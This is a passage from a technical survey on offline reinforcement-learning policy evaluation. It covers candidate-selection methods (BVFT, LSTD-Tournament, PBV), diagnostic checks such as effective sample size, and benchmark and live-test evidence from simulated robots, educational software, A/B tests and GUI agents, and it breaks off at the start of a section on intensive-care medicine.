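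$$\max_j\Big\{\big|\mathbb E_D[h_{ij}\,\delta_i]\big|-\tfrac14\big|\mathbb E_D[h_{ij}(s,a)\,(h_{ij}(s,a)-\gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi))]\big|\Big\}.$$

The second term is a penalty that handles the case where no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate then has some Bellman error, and a very wrong opponent could inflate that candidate's score. The first term grows in proportion to the difference between the candidate and its opponent, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so distant opponents lose their influence. Without the penalty, the selected candidate's error can be any multiple of the best candidate's.

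All three methods fix the x-A-B example, in which squared TD error preferred the wrong values to the true ones.

| Candidate (x, A, B) | Squared TD error | BVFT loss, squared | LSTD-Tournament | PBV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values (5, 10, 0) | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong values (5, 7.5, 2.5) | 6.25 | 3.1 | 6.25 | 2.3 |
| Flat values (5, 5, 5) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |

They also choose correctly between the functions $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$ in the zero-reward two-state process at $\gamma=0.95$, where fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) returned whichever function it started from.

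### What the guarantees require

BVFT needs an unusually strong form of coverage. In every state, the log must give every action a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathcal A}$. No transition may lead to a state with more than $C_{\mathcal S}$ times that state's frequency in the log, even if the transition starts from a state-action pair that no sensible policy would reach. With $C=C_{\mathcal A}C_{\mathcal S}$, Xie and Jiang prove that a number of records of order

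$$\frac{C^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

is enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the best, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times for an ordinary average, and at $\gamma=0.95$ the horizon term alone is about $2.6\times10^{10}$. The coverage condition explains why the result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Foster and colleagues. In their construction, unplanted states lead to Z but no record starts there, so $C_{\mathcal S}$ is infinite.

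LSTD-Tournament has the ordinary rate. If the true function is one of $m$ candidates, the error in $J(\pi)$ is at most

$$\frac{24V_{\max}^3}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of any LSTD matrix that pairs the true function with another candidate. The constants are large. With 15 candidates, 3,200 transitions, 95% confidence and values between 0 and 20, the bound is about $9{,}500/\sigma$. No such matrix can have a $\sigma$ above 800, so the theorem cannot promise an error below about 12 at that sample size, however good the data. Near-duplicate candidates also make $\sigma$ tiny, which is awkward when the candidates come from the same network with slightly different settings.

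PBV tolerates near-duplicates. Its requirement, called coercivity, is that for some $\kappa>0$

$$\big|\mathbb E_D[h(s,a)\,(h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',\pi))]\big|\ \ge\ \kappa\,\mathbb E_D[h(s,a)^2]$$

for the difference $h$ between the best candidate $f^*$ and each other candidate. With $K$ candidates and independent transitions, the selected function $\hat f$ then satisfies

$$\lVert\hat f-Q^\pi\rVert_D\le\lVert f^*-Q^\pi\rVert_D+\frac2\kappa\lVert f^*-\mathcal T^\pi f^*\rVert_D+\frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n}},$$

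where $c$ depends on the size of the candidates and the noise. In the two-state process, $\kappa$ is 0.14 at $\gamma=0.95$ and 0.004 at $\gamma=0.83$. At $\gamma=5/6$ it is zero, and both LSTD-Tournament and PBV give $(1,2)$ the same score as the truth. BVFT still separates them there because it can put the two states in different groups.

An analyst can estimate $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ for every pair of candidates by averaging over records, but the estimates can mislead if two candidates differ mainly in rare states that the sample missed. A guarantee based on coverage alone requires a log that is already close to the target policy. The condition is $\gamma^2C'<1$, where $C'$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency after one step from the log under the target policy to its frequency in the log. At $\gamma=0.95$, $C'$ must be below about 1.11.

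Van der Laan and colleagues provide a version of PBV that weights each record by the density ratio, which removes the coercivity requirement. The analyst then also has to choose among fitted density ratios. Van der Laan and colleagues offer a similar tournament for that choice, which assumes good coverage and bounded, positive ratios.

Zitovsky and colleagues' supervised Bellman validation avoids conditions on pairs of candidates but needs a separate regression for each candidate. Liu and colleagues adapt it to candidates that are simulators. They apply one Bellman update to each candidate's Q-function under every simulator and use the results as the helper class. If one of the simulators is correct, the helper class contains the true update.

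### How the selectors perform on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested selectors against known values using 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different gravity, and another 15 with different levels of random force. In each set, one version served as the real world and supplied 3,200 transitions, and the Q-functions of all 15 were the candidates. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Others sometimes beat it but failed badly when a different version served as the real world. BVFT mostly made the same choices as squared TD error, probably because few records shared a group. When a record is alone in its group, the group average is that record's own target, so the loss becomes squared TD error.

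LSTD-Tournament also beat the simulator-based selectors, which surprised the researchers because those selectors had more information. But it did worse than random selection in one environment when the behaviour policy gave poor coverage. Candidates of intermediate similarity were the hardest to choose among, because very similar ones all give nearly the right value and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

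van der Laan and colleagues reused these candidates and added DeepOPE, a benchmark with eleven target policies for each simulated robot. For each of 220 combinations of robot, dataset and policy, they fitted 60 FQE candidates with different networks, learning rates and training lengths. The table gives the mean absolute error of the selected value estimate. Hopper errors are in units of return, and DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the robot's best and worst target policies.

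| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV with softened density-ratio weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper, the tournament methods are clearly better than squared TD error, and PBV is modestly better than LSTD-Tournament. With good coverage, PBV's advantage over the unnormalised version is 0.69 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.15). With poor coverage, the interval includes zero.

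On DeepOPE the tournaments are nearly tied, and all do badly. Someone who knew the range could guess its midpoint for every policy and never be wrong by more than 0.5. With sixteen times as much validation data, PBV's error was still 0.601, so noise in the validation sample was not the main problem. In a separate test on four robots, each logged trajectory followed one of the eleven policies, chosen at random, and PBV's error was only 0.091. Better coverage seems to have helped far more than any choice of selector.

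### When every candidate is wrong

In the main Hopper tests, one candidate was the true function, but an analyst with a hospital's records can't be sure that any candidate is. When Liu and colleagues left the true version out, all the methods' errors tended to grow as the remaining versions became less like it. If the flat function $(5,5,5)$ is the only candidate in the x-A-B example, BVFT, LSTD-Tournament and PBV all give it a loss of zero, the same as the true function's in the table above. The candidates also supply the tests, so a poor set of candidates makes the tests weak. Adding more varied candidates improves the tests, even if none of the additions is a plausible winner.

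PBV's guarantee covers misspecified candidate sets, but it only bounds the selected function's error relative to that of the best candidate. Even if the log has the target policy's long-run distribution, the bound is 13.5 times the best candidate's error at $\gamma=0.95$ and 29 times at $\gamma=0.99$. If the best candidate is off by a tenth of the scale, both bounds exceed the full scale and are therefore uninformative.

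### Reading a pass and a fail

Any check on logged data, including a selector's loss, is a calculation on the log. Suppose a check raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ in a process where the function class is right. In another process where the class is wrong, the probability of an alarm is at most

$$\alpha+\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two processes give to any set of possible logs. In the fresh-coin and fixed-payment worlds, TV was at most 0.005, which gave the detection limit of 5.5%. The same limit applies to a whole battery of checks, because the battery is also a calculation on the log.

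A check can refute a model but cannot establish realisability. If a fitted function violates the Bellman equation, the violation alone does not show whether the function class is wrong, the recorded state is incomplete, or the optimiser stopped too early. Failures can also occur by chance. Seven independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. If an analyst keeps changing the network until every check passes, the held-out records have become training data, and passing is weaker evidence for the model.

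### A good held-out Bellman fit

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises analysts to test the function class before relying on any guarantee. The analyst collects episodes under a random or diverse policy and fits value functions backwards from the last stage. The analyst then computes the mean squared difference between each fitted value and its one-step target on held-out records. If this is at most $\varepsilon^2$ at every stage, the class passes and, according to the survey, "the guarantees are likely to apply".

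This score is squared TD error, so it includes noise. In the x-A-B example, the class of all functions on the three states is both realisable and complete. With plenty of data, its mean squared residual is 0 at the second stage, where A and B give their rewards, and 25 at the first. According to the survey, small residuals at late stages and large ones at early stages indicate a failure of completeness. This example shows the same pattern even though the class is complete, because the 25 comes entirely from the random move to A or B.

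A pass is more informative, because noise can only raise the score. A low score therefore limits the fitted function's Bellman error on the tested data. If $C$ bounds the density ratio at every step, the error in the estimated value over $H$ steps is at most $H\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the test's tolerance. But $\varepsilon$ cannot be small when outcomes are uncertain. If a dose succeeds 80% of the time, the variance of the reward is 0.16, so even the true function fails unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4. Over 20 steps with perfect coverage, a pass at that tolerance guarantees only that the error is at most 8 on a scale of 20.

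The test also gives the same result in the fresh-coin and fixed-payment worlds. A hospital cannot collect episodes under a random policy, and on its ordinary records the additive model in the insulin example matches all three logged success rates, so it passes the test whatever the success rate of the missing dose. The survey's conclusion is therefore too strong for most problems where anyone would need it.

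A better version regresses the TD errors on the state and action. Let $e=f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ be the Bellman error of the fitted function $f$, let $\delta$ be its TD error on each record, and let $g$ be any prediction of $\delta$ learned from separate records. Then

$$\mathbb E_D[2g\delta-g^2]=\mathbb E_D[e^2]-\mathbb E_D[(e-g)^2]\ \le\ \mathbb E_D[e^2].$$

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the squared Bellman error however bad $g$ is, and an analyst can estimate it from held-out records. If it is clearly above zero, $f$ is not the true Q-function for the recorded state. If it is near zero, either $f$ satisfies the Bellman equation on the log or the regression missed the pattern. For the wrong values in the x-A-B example, a constant $g$ gives a bound of 0, while a $g$ that separates A from B gives 3.125, the full squared Bellman error.

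The regression should use different features from the original fit. LSTD makes its residuals uncorrelated with its own features, so regressing them on those features will detect no error. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$, even a constant detects error that the feature $(1,2)$ misses, because the average Bellman error is $-0.01$ rather than zero.

In one-step problems with known logging probabilities, the noise term is the same for every candidate, so held-out error ranks reward models fairly. However, analysts often refit the winning model on all the data. In *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) point out that refitting can change the ranking when the number of features is comparable to the number of records. Their correction scores the refitted model directly, under assumptions that include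 normally distributed features.

### Effective sample size and extreme weights

For estimators that reweight records, the usual first check is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. In the coin-toss problem with 1,000 trajectories, an analyst will usually find at most one matching trajectory. If there is one, the ESS is 1. A low ESS shows that the estimate depends on a few records.

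Recommended thresholds for the effective sample size (ESS) differ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as practical defaults, an ESS of at least 200 and a 99th-percentile weight of at most 30. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest discarding fitted ratios whose ESS is below 1% or 5% of the sample. With 10,000 records, an ESS of 300 meets the 200 minimum and the 1% threshold but not the 5% threshold.

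A high ESS does not show that the log covers the target policy. Take 10,000 patients in the insulin example and suppose half of the 8,000 with a reading of 200 received each dose. The target policy gives them the standard dose, so 4,000 records have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of zero. The ESS is 4,000 and the largest weight is 2, which passes every rule above, although the log has no record of the action the policy takes for the other 2,000 patients. The average weight reveals the gap, because it is 0.8 and should be 1. Many programs rescale weights to average 1, which hides the gap, so the analyst should check the average before rescaling.

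Fitted weights can also look better than they are. A ratio class that contains only constants always gives an ESS of $n$. The survey's procedure caps the weights before checking them, so weights capped at 30 or less always pass the 99th-percentile rule.

For linear classes, the same survey includes a check on leverage scores, which measure how unusual a record's features are among the logged records. The check passes if the 95th percentile of these scores is at most 0.5. The scores sum to at most the number of features $d$, so the check always passes once there are more than $40d$ records. It would be more useful to compute leverage for the actions the target policy would take in the logged states.

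In the survey's worked example, a new policy for a small grid world fails all three tests with 5,000 episodes of random behaviour, with an effective sample size (ESS) of 74. Adding 200 episodes collected with a slightly randomised version of the new policy raises the ESS to 312, and the policy passes all three tests. Collecting those episodes required trying the policy out, which offline evaluation is meant to avoid.

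### Recovering the behaviour policy's value

The log contains the behaviour policy's returns, so an analyst can run the pipeline with that policy as the target and compare the estimate with the average logged return. A clear mismatch points to a coding error, a poor fit or a badly chosen discount factor. A pipeline that fails this easy check should not be used to evaluate other policies.

An estimator can easily pass this check and still be wrong about other policies, because the check involves no change of policy. In the survival example with hidden severity, the estimate for the clinicians' own policy is exactly right, at 74.25%, but the logged survival rates behind it rank treating everyone and treating no one in the wrong order. In one-step problems, an ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept always reproduces the average reward of its training records, so the check is meaningful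 only on held-out patients.

### Comparing estimators, features and seeds

If two estimators with different assumptions disagree by more than their sampling error, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The true value may not lie between the two estimates. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$, the equal-weights estimator, LSTD and their doubly robust combination all overestimate the value, so averaging the three would be worse than using the closest one.

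Agreement between estimators is less reassuring when they share equations or assumptions. LSTD and the linear minimax methods agree because they solve the same equations. Estimators that all assume no hidden confounding can also agree on a wrong value, as they do in the survival example. Agreement between FQE and importance sampling with recorded probabilities is more reassuring if the importance-sampling estimate is precise, because importance sampling does not depend on a class of value functions.

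Refitting with different random seeds, features or network sizes tests whether the data determine the estimate. A wide spread often means that the estimate depends on actions missing from the log. It can also mean that the fitting is unstable. In preliminary work, Liu and colleagues found that FQE often diverged for policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a method that discourages high values for unlogged actions.

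A narrow spread of estimates across random seeds shows only that training is stable. In the insulin example, every fit of the additive model gives the same policy value. The analyst can see how weakly the logged data constrain that value only by switching to a model class that lets the effect of the dose depend on the reading. Larger networks with the same inputs may all extrapolate in the same way, so varying the features and the form of the model is better than adding layers.

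### Asking experts about influential records

An analyst can remove each record in turn, measure how far the estimate moves, and show clinicians the records that move it most. Removing the one matching trajectory from the coin-toss log lowers the estimate from about 13,450 to 0. In hospital data, a clinician might see that an influential dose has the wrong time on the chart, or that a patient went untreated because the family had chosen palliative care. The second finding is especially valuable because it identifies a hidden confounder that calculations on the recorded variables might not have revealed.

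The method works less well when the error is spread over the whole log. With 1,000 records in the two-state example, removing any one leaves the LSTD estimate between 0.0496 and 0.0504, although the true value is 0.01. Each record is accurate and has little influence, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong. Experts also see only what happened to logged patients, so they should separately review the states where the target policy differs most from practice.

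### Trials in a fitted simulator

The last check tests the estimator in a simulator, where the target policy's true performance can be measured. The analyst fits the simulator to the log, generates artificial logs with the behaviour policy, runs the estimator on them and compares the estimates with the target policy's actual performance in the simulator. This can reveal divergence, excessive variance and confidence intervals that are too narrow. If the estimator fails in the simulator, there is little reason to trust it on the real log, which is probably harder.

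A common way to choose a simulator can favour the wrong one. It draws a next state from each simulator and measures the distance from the recorded state, where lower is better. Suppose glucose an hour from now has an unpredictable component with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. With squared distance, the correct simulator scores 200 on average, because both the simulated and recorded states vary, while a simulator that always predicts the mean scores 100. The simulator without randomness therefore gets the better score, and squared TD error would look like a sound test in it. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of selection did badly in noisy versions of Hopper. Held-out likelihood avoids the bias, but complex simulators often do not provide the probabilities it requires.

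A simulator can also contain the same error as the estimator. If the analyst simulates the insulin example with the additive model, FQE with the same model returns 0.73, which is correct in that simulator. For a harder test, the analyst can build several simulators that fit the log equally well but differ where it has no data. If the missing dose has a success rate of 0.9, the estimate of 0.73 is 0.09 too low, and if the rate is 0.1, it is 0.07 too high. Both simulators reproduce the log, so a clinician has to judge which is more plausible.

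## How wrong have estimates been where the truth was known?

Measuring the error of an offline estimate requires running the target policy. This is easy with simulated games and robots, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Live tests on students, shoppers or phone apps are rarer.

The studies measure two kinds of error. Value error is the distance between the estimate and $J(\pi)$, and ranking error is error in the order of several candidate policies. An estimator can do well on one and badly on the other. An estimator that is 50 points too high for every policy still ranks them perfectly, while one that gives every policy the same average value may have a small value error but cannot rank them. A hospital deciding whether a new policy is good enough needs an accurate value, while a team that can test only one of ten candidates needs an accurate ranking.

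### Thirty-three estimators and no winner

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to an Atari racing game. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They measured each estimator's error as the squared error divided by the squared true value, and counted how often it came within 10% of the best estimator.

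| Estimator | Within 10% of the best | Conditions that suited it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% | Severe misspecification |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 23.7% | Random outcomes, target policy far from the behaviour policy |
| Density ratio over states | 19.0% | Long horizons, similar policies |
| Stepwise weighted importance sampling | 4.7% | Short horizons, similar policies |

MAGIC, a relative of the doubly robust estimator, uses importance weights for the early part of a trajectory and a fitted Q-function for the rest, and chooses the switching points from the data. Even MAGIC was more than 10% behind the best estimator in 70% of the conditions.

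The most accurate estimator depended largely on which assumption failed. When part of the state was hidden in one environment, estimators that combined importance weights with a fitted function did much better than those that used the fitted function alone. When the behaviour policy had to be estimated from a small log, the order reversed, and plain FQE could be more accurate than its doubly robust version. An analyst with hospital records may face both problems.

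The error bound for importance sampling depends on the largest single-step ratio raised to the power of the horizon. Voloshin and colleagues built two scenarios in which this quantity was identical, one with longer episodes and the other with a target policy further from the behaviour policy. Compared with a baseline of short episodes and similar policies, the estimates were about 10 times less accurate in the first scenario and about 100 times less accurate in the second.

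In the racing game, where episodes last 1,000 steps, no estimator that relied on a fitted function convincingly beat the average return in the log, which does not depend on the target policy.

### Accurate values and good rankings

The study by Voloshin and colleagues included only policies whose actions all had some chance of appearing in the log. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Fu, Norouzi and colleagues wanted to see what happens with less helpful data. Their benchmark, the source of the DeepOPE tasks in the previous section, has 10 to 96 target policies per task. They ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value.

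In the benchmark's favourable part, the data come from several agents throughout their training, and the target policies were trained on those data, so the policies tend to stay close to the data. In the shifted part, the data come from sources such as human operators, random behaviour or a single expert, and the target policies were trained separately. The table gives median results across tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Regret is the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate, scaled so that choosing the best policy in the set gives 0 and choosing the worst gives 1.

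| Method | Favourable: value error | Favourable: rank correlation | Shifted: value error | Shifted: rank correlation | Shifted: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 9.7 | 0.90 | not run | not run | not run |
| FQE, squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Density ratio (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
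| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

(The two columns of value errors use different units of return and cannot be compared with each other.)

On shifted data, importance sampling had the largest median value error but the smallest median regret, which shows that value errors are a poor guide to which method will choose the best policy. The result does not support recommending importance sampling in general, because FQE had the lowest mean regret across tasks. Importance sampling was also at a disadvantage here because the benchmark does not provide the logging probabilities. The researchers estimated them, and had to add artificial noise to deterministic policies to obtain any weights.

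The mismatch between value error and rank correlation is sharper on individual tasks. When a simulated arm had to insert a ball, the autoregressive model had a lower value error than FQE (17.1 against 36.3) but a worse rank correlation (−0.33 against 0.70). For the running robot HalfCheetah, FQE's value error was about the same with expert data (1,031) as with random data (938), but its rank correlation fell from 0.78 to −0.11. These correlations are noisy because each set has only eleven policies, and the −0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.41.

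Fu and colleagues looked at how the two strongest methods failed on the favourable tasks. The learned model failed by giving all policies similar values, and a version of FQE failed by greatly overestimating poor policies. FQE's failure is more dangerous for deployment, because an analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate may then deploy a bad one. On one shifted task, in which a robot hand moves a ball, the policy that FQE ranked highest was the worst of the eleven, or close to it.

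Conclusions about learned models can also depend heavily on the benchmark. Voloshin and colleagues found them among the worst of the methods that fit a function, especially with images or many variables. Two years later, an autoregressive model, which predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, performed best on the favourable half of the new benchmark. Both the model and its data were better than in the earlier study.

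Progress on the shifted half has been slow, as the large errors of the 2026 selectors on the same robots showed.

### Good features and growing errors

These benchmarks do not show whether a neural network's poor estimate comes from bad data or from the network's inability to express the true Q-function. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that comes close to ruling out the second explanation.

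1. They trained an agent in the ordinary way, by trial and error in the simulator, on six standard tasks. The final policy became the target policy.
2. They took the last hidden layer of the agent's own value network as the features. A linear function of these features had served to evaluate that very policy during training, so realisability should hold approximately.
3. They collected one million records from the target policy itself.
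4. They added other records, either up to two million from random behaviour or one million from one of four weaker policies. They never removed any of the original million.
5. They ran FQE and least-squares temporal-difference estimation (LSTD) with linear functions of the features, and compared the results with true values at 100 random states.

Extra records of this kind made the estimates worse, although in supervised learning they would usually do little harm if the class contained the true function. The table gives LSTD's root-mean-square error in two walking tasks, where the average true values were 321 and 337.

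| Records added to the original million | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million random | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million random | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million random | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The relative error rose from 0.7% to 5% for Hopper and from 4% to 20% for Walker2d. The first row shows that the class contains a function with an error of only 2.2 on Hopper, so the larger errors in the rows below mean that the estimator moved away from that function.

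Poor coverage cannot be the reason either. At least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, so no state-action pair was more than three times as common in that policy's records as in the full log. The more likely cause is the one that made FQE diverge in the two-state example. Wang and colleagues derive the many-feature version of that example's multiplier, a matrix whose powers determine the error after each round. Without completeness, their analysis guarantees stability only if, in every direction, the features one step later are at most slightly more spread out than the features in the log. At $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is about 2%.

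In an artificial problem with 100 features, an exactly linear Q-function and no randomness, the error of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) grew exponentially whether it had 100 or 200 records, though much more slowly with 200. Its error sometimes grew exponentially in the robot tasks too, and it exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of a task and a weaker policy.

Such errors were often too large to settle even the simplest question, whether the target policy is better than the weaker one. The target policy was better in 22 of the 24 combinations. FQE's error was smaller than the true difference in only 5 of those 22, and 4 of the 5 were in HalfCheetah, where the differences were very large. The comparison is somewhat harsh on FQE, because errors at single states can partly cancel when averaged over starting states. However, it also favours FQE because the researchers chose the regularisation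 strength using the true values, which no offline analyst can do.

The argument has a gap, because nobody showed that a value network's features, though good enough for training, can express the exact Q-function at the states random behaviour visits. Some of the growth in error could therefore come from misspecification at states the target policy rarely reaches. This makes little difference to the analyst, because a class that looked excellent on the policy's own data still gave bad answers when other data were added. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that importance sampling with correct weights would have worked well here, because so much of the data came from the target policy.

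### Policies chosen offline and tried on students

Some of the clearest live tests come from educational software. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) wanted to choose the order in which a game introduces concepts. A student's knowledge is hidden and the recorded state has many variables, so it was unclear which features to use. They compared policies built on different features with an unbiased offline method, and used the results to develop a better way of compressing those features. They then deployed the best policies to 2,000 students. The learned adaptive policy beat both a random order and one designed by an expert, and raised the achievement-based reward by 32%.

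This is a success for offline evaluation in a setting where a fitted Q-function would have been hard to trust. But it is evidence only about ranking, because a policy can beat its rivals by 32% even if the offline estimate of its value was far from the truth.

Other classroom experiments have gone less well. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) begins by observing that new ways of teaching often bring no improvement when tested. A common way to screen ideas beforehand is to fit a model of how students learn, then simulate the new policy on it. But a policy optimised on a student model can exploit that model's mistakes, and *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2017 paper for the warning that such policies may fail with real students.

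*Robust Evaluation Matrix* proposes simulating each policy under several student models that make different assumptions, and counting one policy as better than another only if it wins under all of them. This catches a policy whose advantage depends on one model's assumptions. It can't catch an error that all the models share, and it will also reject some policies that would have worked.

Girard and colleagues use importance weighting instead of student models for some of their estimates. They treat each exercise as a one-step choice of difficulty and learn policies from four datasets, the largest with 100,000 students and almost three million answers. They report consistent improvements over the logged policy, but these are offline estimates, and no student has yet used the new policies. The reward is the difficulty of a correctly answered exercise, which may or may not track learning. The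 method also estimates each student's ability from the complete record, including answers given after the decision the estimate is supposed to inform, which a live system would not have.

Tutoring offers few chances to check an estimate against the true result. Gao, Yang and Chi note in *Get a Head Start* that developers have to derive a policy entirely offline and then deploy it directly to the next semester's students. They add that different subgroups of students can do better under different policies, so an accurate estimate of a policy's average result could still hide harm to some students.

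### Offline estimates and A/B tests

Websites can check estimates more easily because they can run A/B tests, in which a company assigns visitors at random to one of two policies and compares the results. If the company also records the probability of every choice, an analyst can estimate each policy's value from the other policy's log and compare the estimate with the measured value. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) provides public logs for this sort of check, collected under different policies on one shopping platform.

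The measured outcome is also uncertain. If 1% of visitors click and 100,000 visitors see the new policy, the 95% margin on the measured click rate is about 6% of its value, so the test could not reliably detect a 3% error in an offline estimate. Visitors' interests can also change between the log and the test, which would make an estimate that was right for the logged period look wrong.

Good agreement in these tests should raise confidence in the method only for similar problems. Choosing an item for one visit is a one-step decision with recorded probabilities, so realisability hardly matters. It does matter when a company estimates the effect on a customer's behaviour over months, or when the new policy shows items that the old one never showed, as in the Yahoo news experiment of Khan and colleagues.

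### Offline scores for software agents

Developers face a related problem with software agents, which are language models that operate phones and websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Testing an agent live is slow, so developers often score it on recorded demonstrations instead, checking at each screen whether it chooses the same action as the demonstrator. The score does not estimate $J(\pi)$, but people use it for the same purpose, to predict which agent will complete more tasks.

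Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, analyse when such a score is informative. Let $M_{\text{off}}$ be the offline score, $H$ the number of steps and $C$ the largest ratio between how often the agent meets a screen at some step and how often that screen occurs in the demonstrations. Let $\bar\eta$ be the agent's average probability of choosing a valid action other than the demonstrated one. If every failed task contains at least one invalid action and the demonstrations cover every screen the agent can reach, the probability of success satisfies

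$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ 1-H\,C\,\big(1-M_{\text{off}}-\bar\eta\big).$$

The factor $C$ is a form of coverage, and $\bar\eta$ cannot be determined from the demonstrations, because they give only one correct action per screen. The bound is loose. For a 20-step task with $C=1$, it exceeds zero only if the agent chooses valid actions more than 95% of the time. The strongest agent in the study matched 64% of demonstrated actions on long tasks, so the bound is uninformative unless more than another 31% of its actions were valid alternatives.

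The score predicted success better than this suggests. The researchers saved many versions of two models during training and compared their offline scores with their success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks in a working environment. The correlation across all versions was 0.76. It was much stronger when training penalised moving away from the starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations.

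| Training | Correlation of scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The penalty keeps the agent near the screens and actions in the demonstrations. This fits the theory and the robot benchmarks, where estimates were most accurate for policies that stayed close to the data. Part of the correlation probably arises because the comparison pools a larger and a smaller model at different stages of training, and both scores tend to rise with size and training.

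Comparing different agents is a harder test. Yang and colleagues give both scores for thirteen single-model agents, and the rank correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.86. The Qwen models below are general open models, and the GUI-Libra models are Qwen models with further training.

| Agent | Demonstrated actions matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 7.8% |
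| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 30.4% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

The offline score ranks the models roughly correctly, but it can be badly wrong about a particular pair. The two Qwen2.5 models are 2.5 points apart offline, which is within the noise of a 398-sample test, but one completes almost four times as many tasks as the other. GUI-Libra-3B scores higher than Qwen3-VL-8B offline but lower online.

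A design choice can raise a model's offline score while lowering its live score. When the researchers told a model, after one stage of training, to act without first writing out its reasoning, its score on recorded web tasks rose from 32.0% to 37.1%, but its success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. A developer who tuned that setting offline would have chosen the agent that did worse on AndroidWorld. The recordings can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found mistakes in roughly 20% of the actions or click positions in a widely used set of demonstrations and corrected them before testing.

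### Which policies reach a test

Outside simulators, a policy has both an estimate and a known true value only if somebody judged it safe and promising enough to try. This selection affects the record of estimation errors in two opposing ways.

Policies judged safe enough to test live usually resemble current practice. The log covers such policies well and their estimates tend to be accurate, so live tests will make offline evaluation look more reliable than it is for policies that depart further from the log. Accurate estimates for small changes to a website are little evidence that an estimate for a radically different insulin protocol is accurate.

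Choosing the most promising policy has the reverse effect. Suppose that ten policies all have a true value of 10, and that their estimates have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest estimate will average 13.1. If the team tests only that policy, it will find that the estimate was about 3 too high on average, even though the estimator is unbiased. It also won't discover when a good policy received a low estimate, because it doesn't test those policies.

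Simulators avoid the safety filter because a bad policy harms no one in simulation, but simulated benchmarks favour the estimators in other ways. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks draw their data from the training of an agent much like the one under evaluation, and that developers often tune their methods with access to the simulator. Fu and colleagues report from experience that all methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy. Such data and tuning make published errors smaller than an analyst should expect from a log that somebody else collected for another purpose.

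## What has happened in intensive-care medicine?

Intensive-care units keep detailed records, but they rarely find out how a different policy would have performed. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied on historical records alone, two used a simulator, and three tested their policy prospectively on people. For most of these policies, then, nobody has compared the estimated performance with a measured result. Researchers have learned about the errors in such estimates mainly by re-examining the data and running simulations, and much of what they know concerns one disease.

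### The AI Clinician

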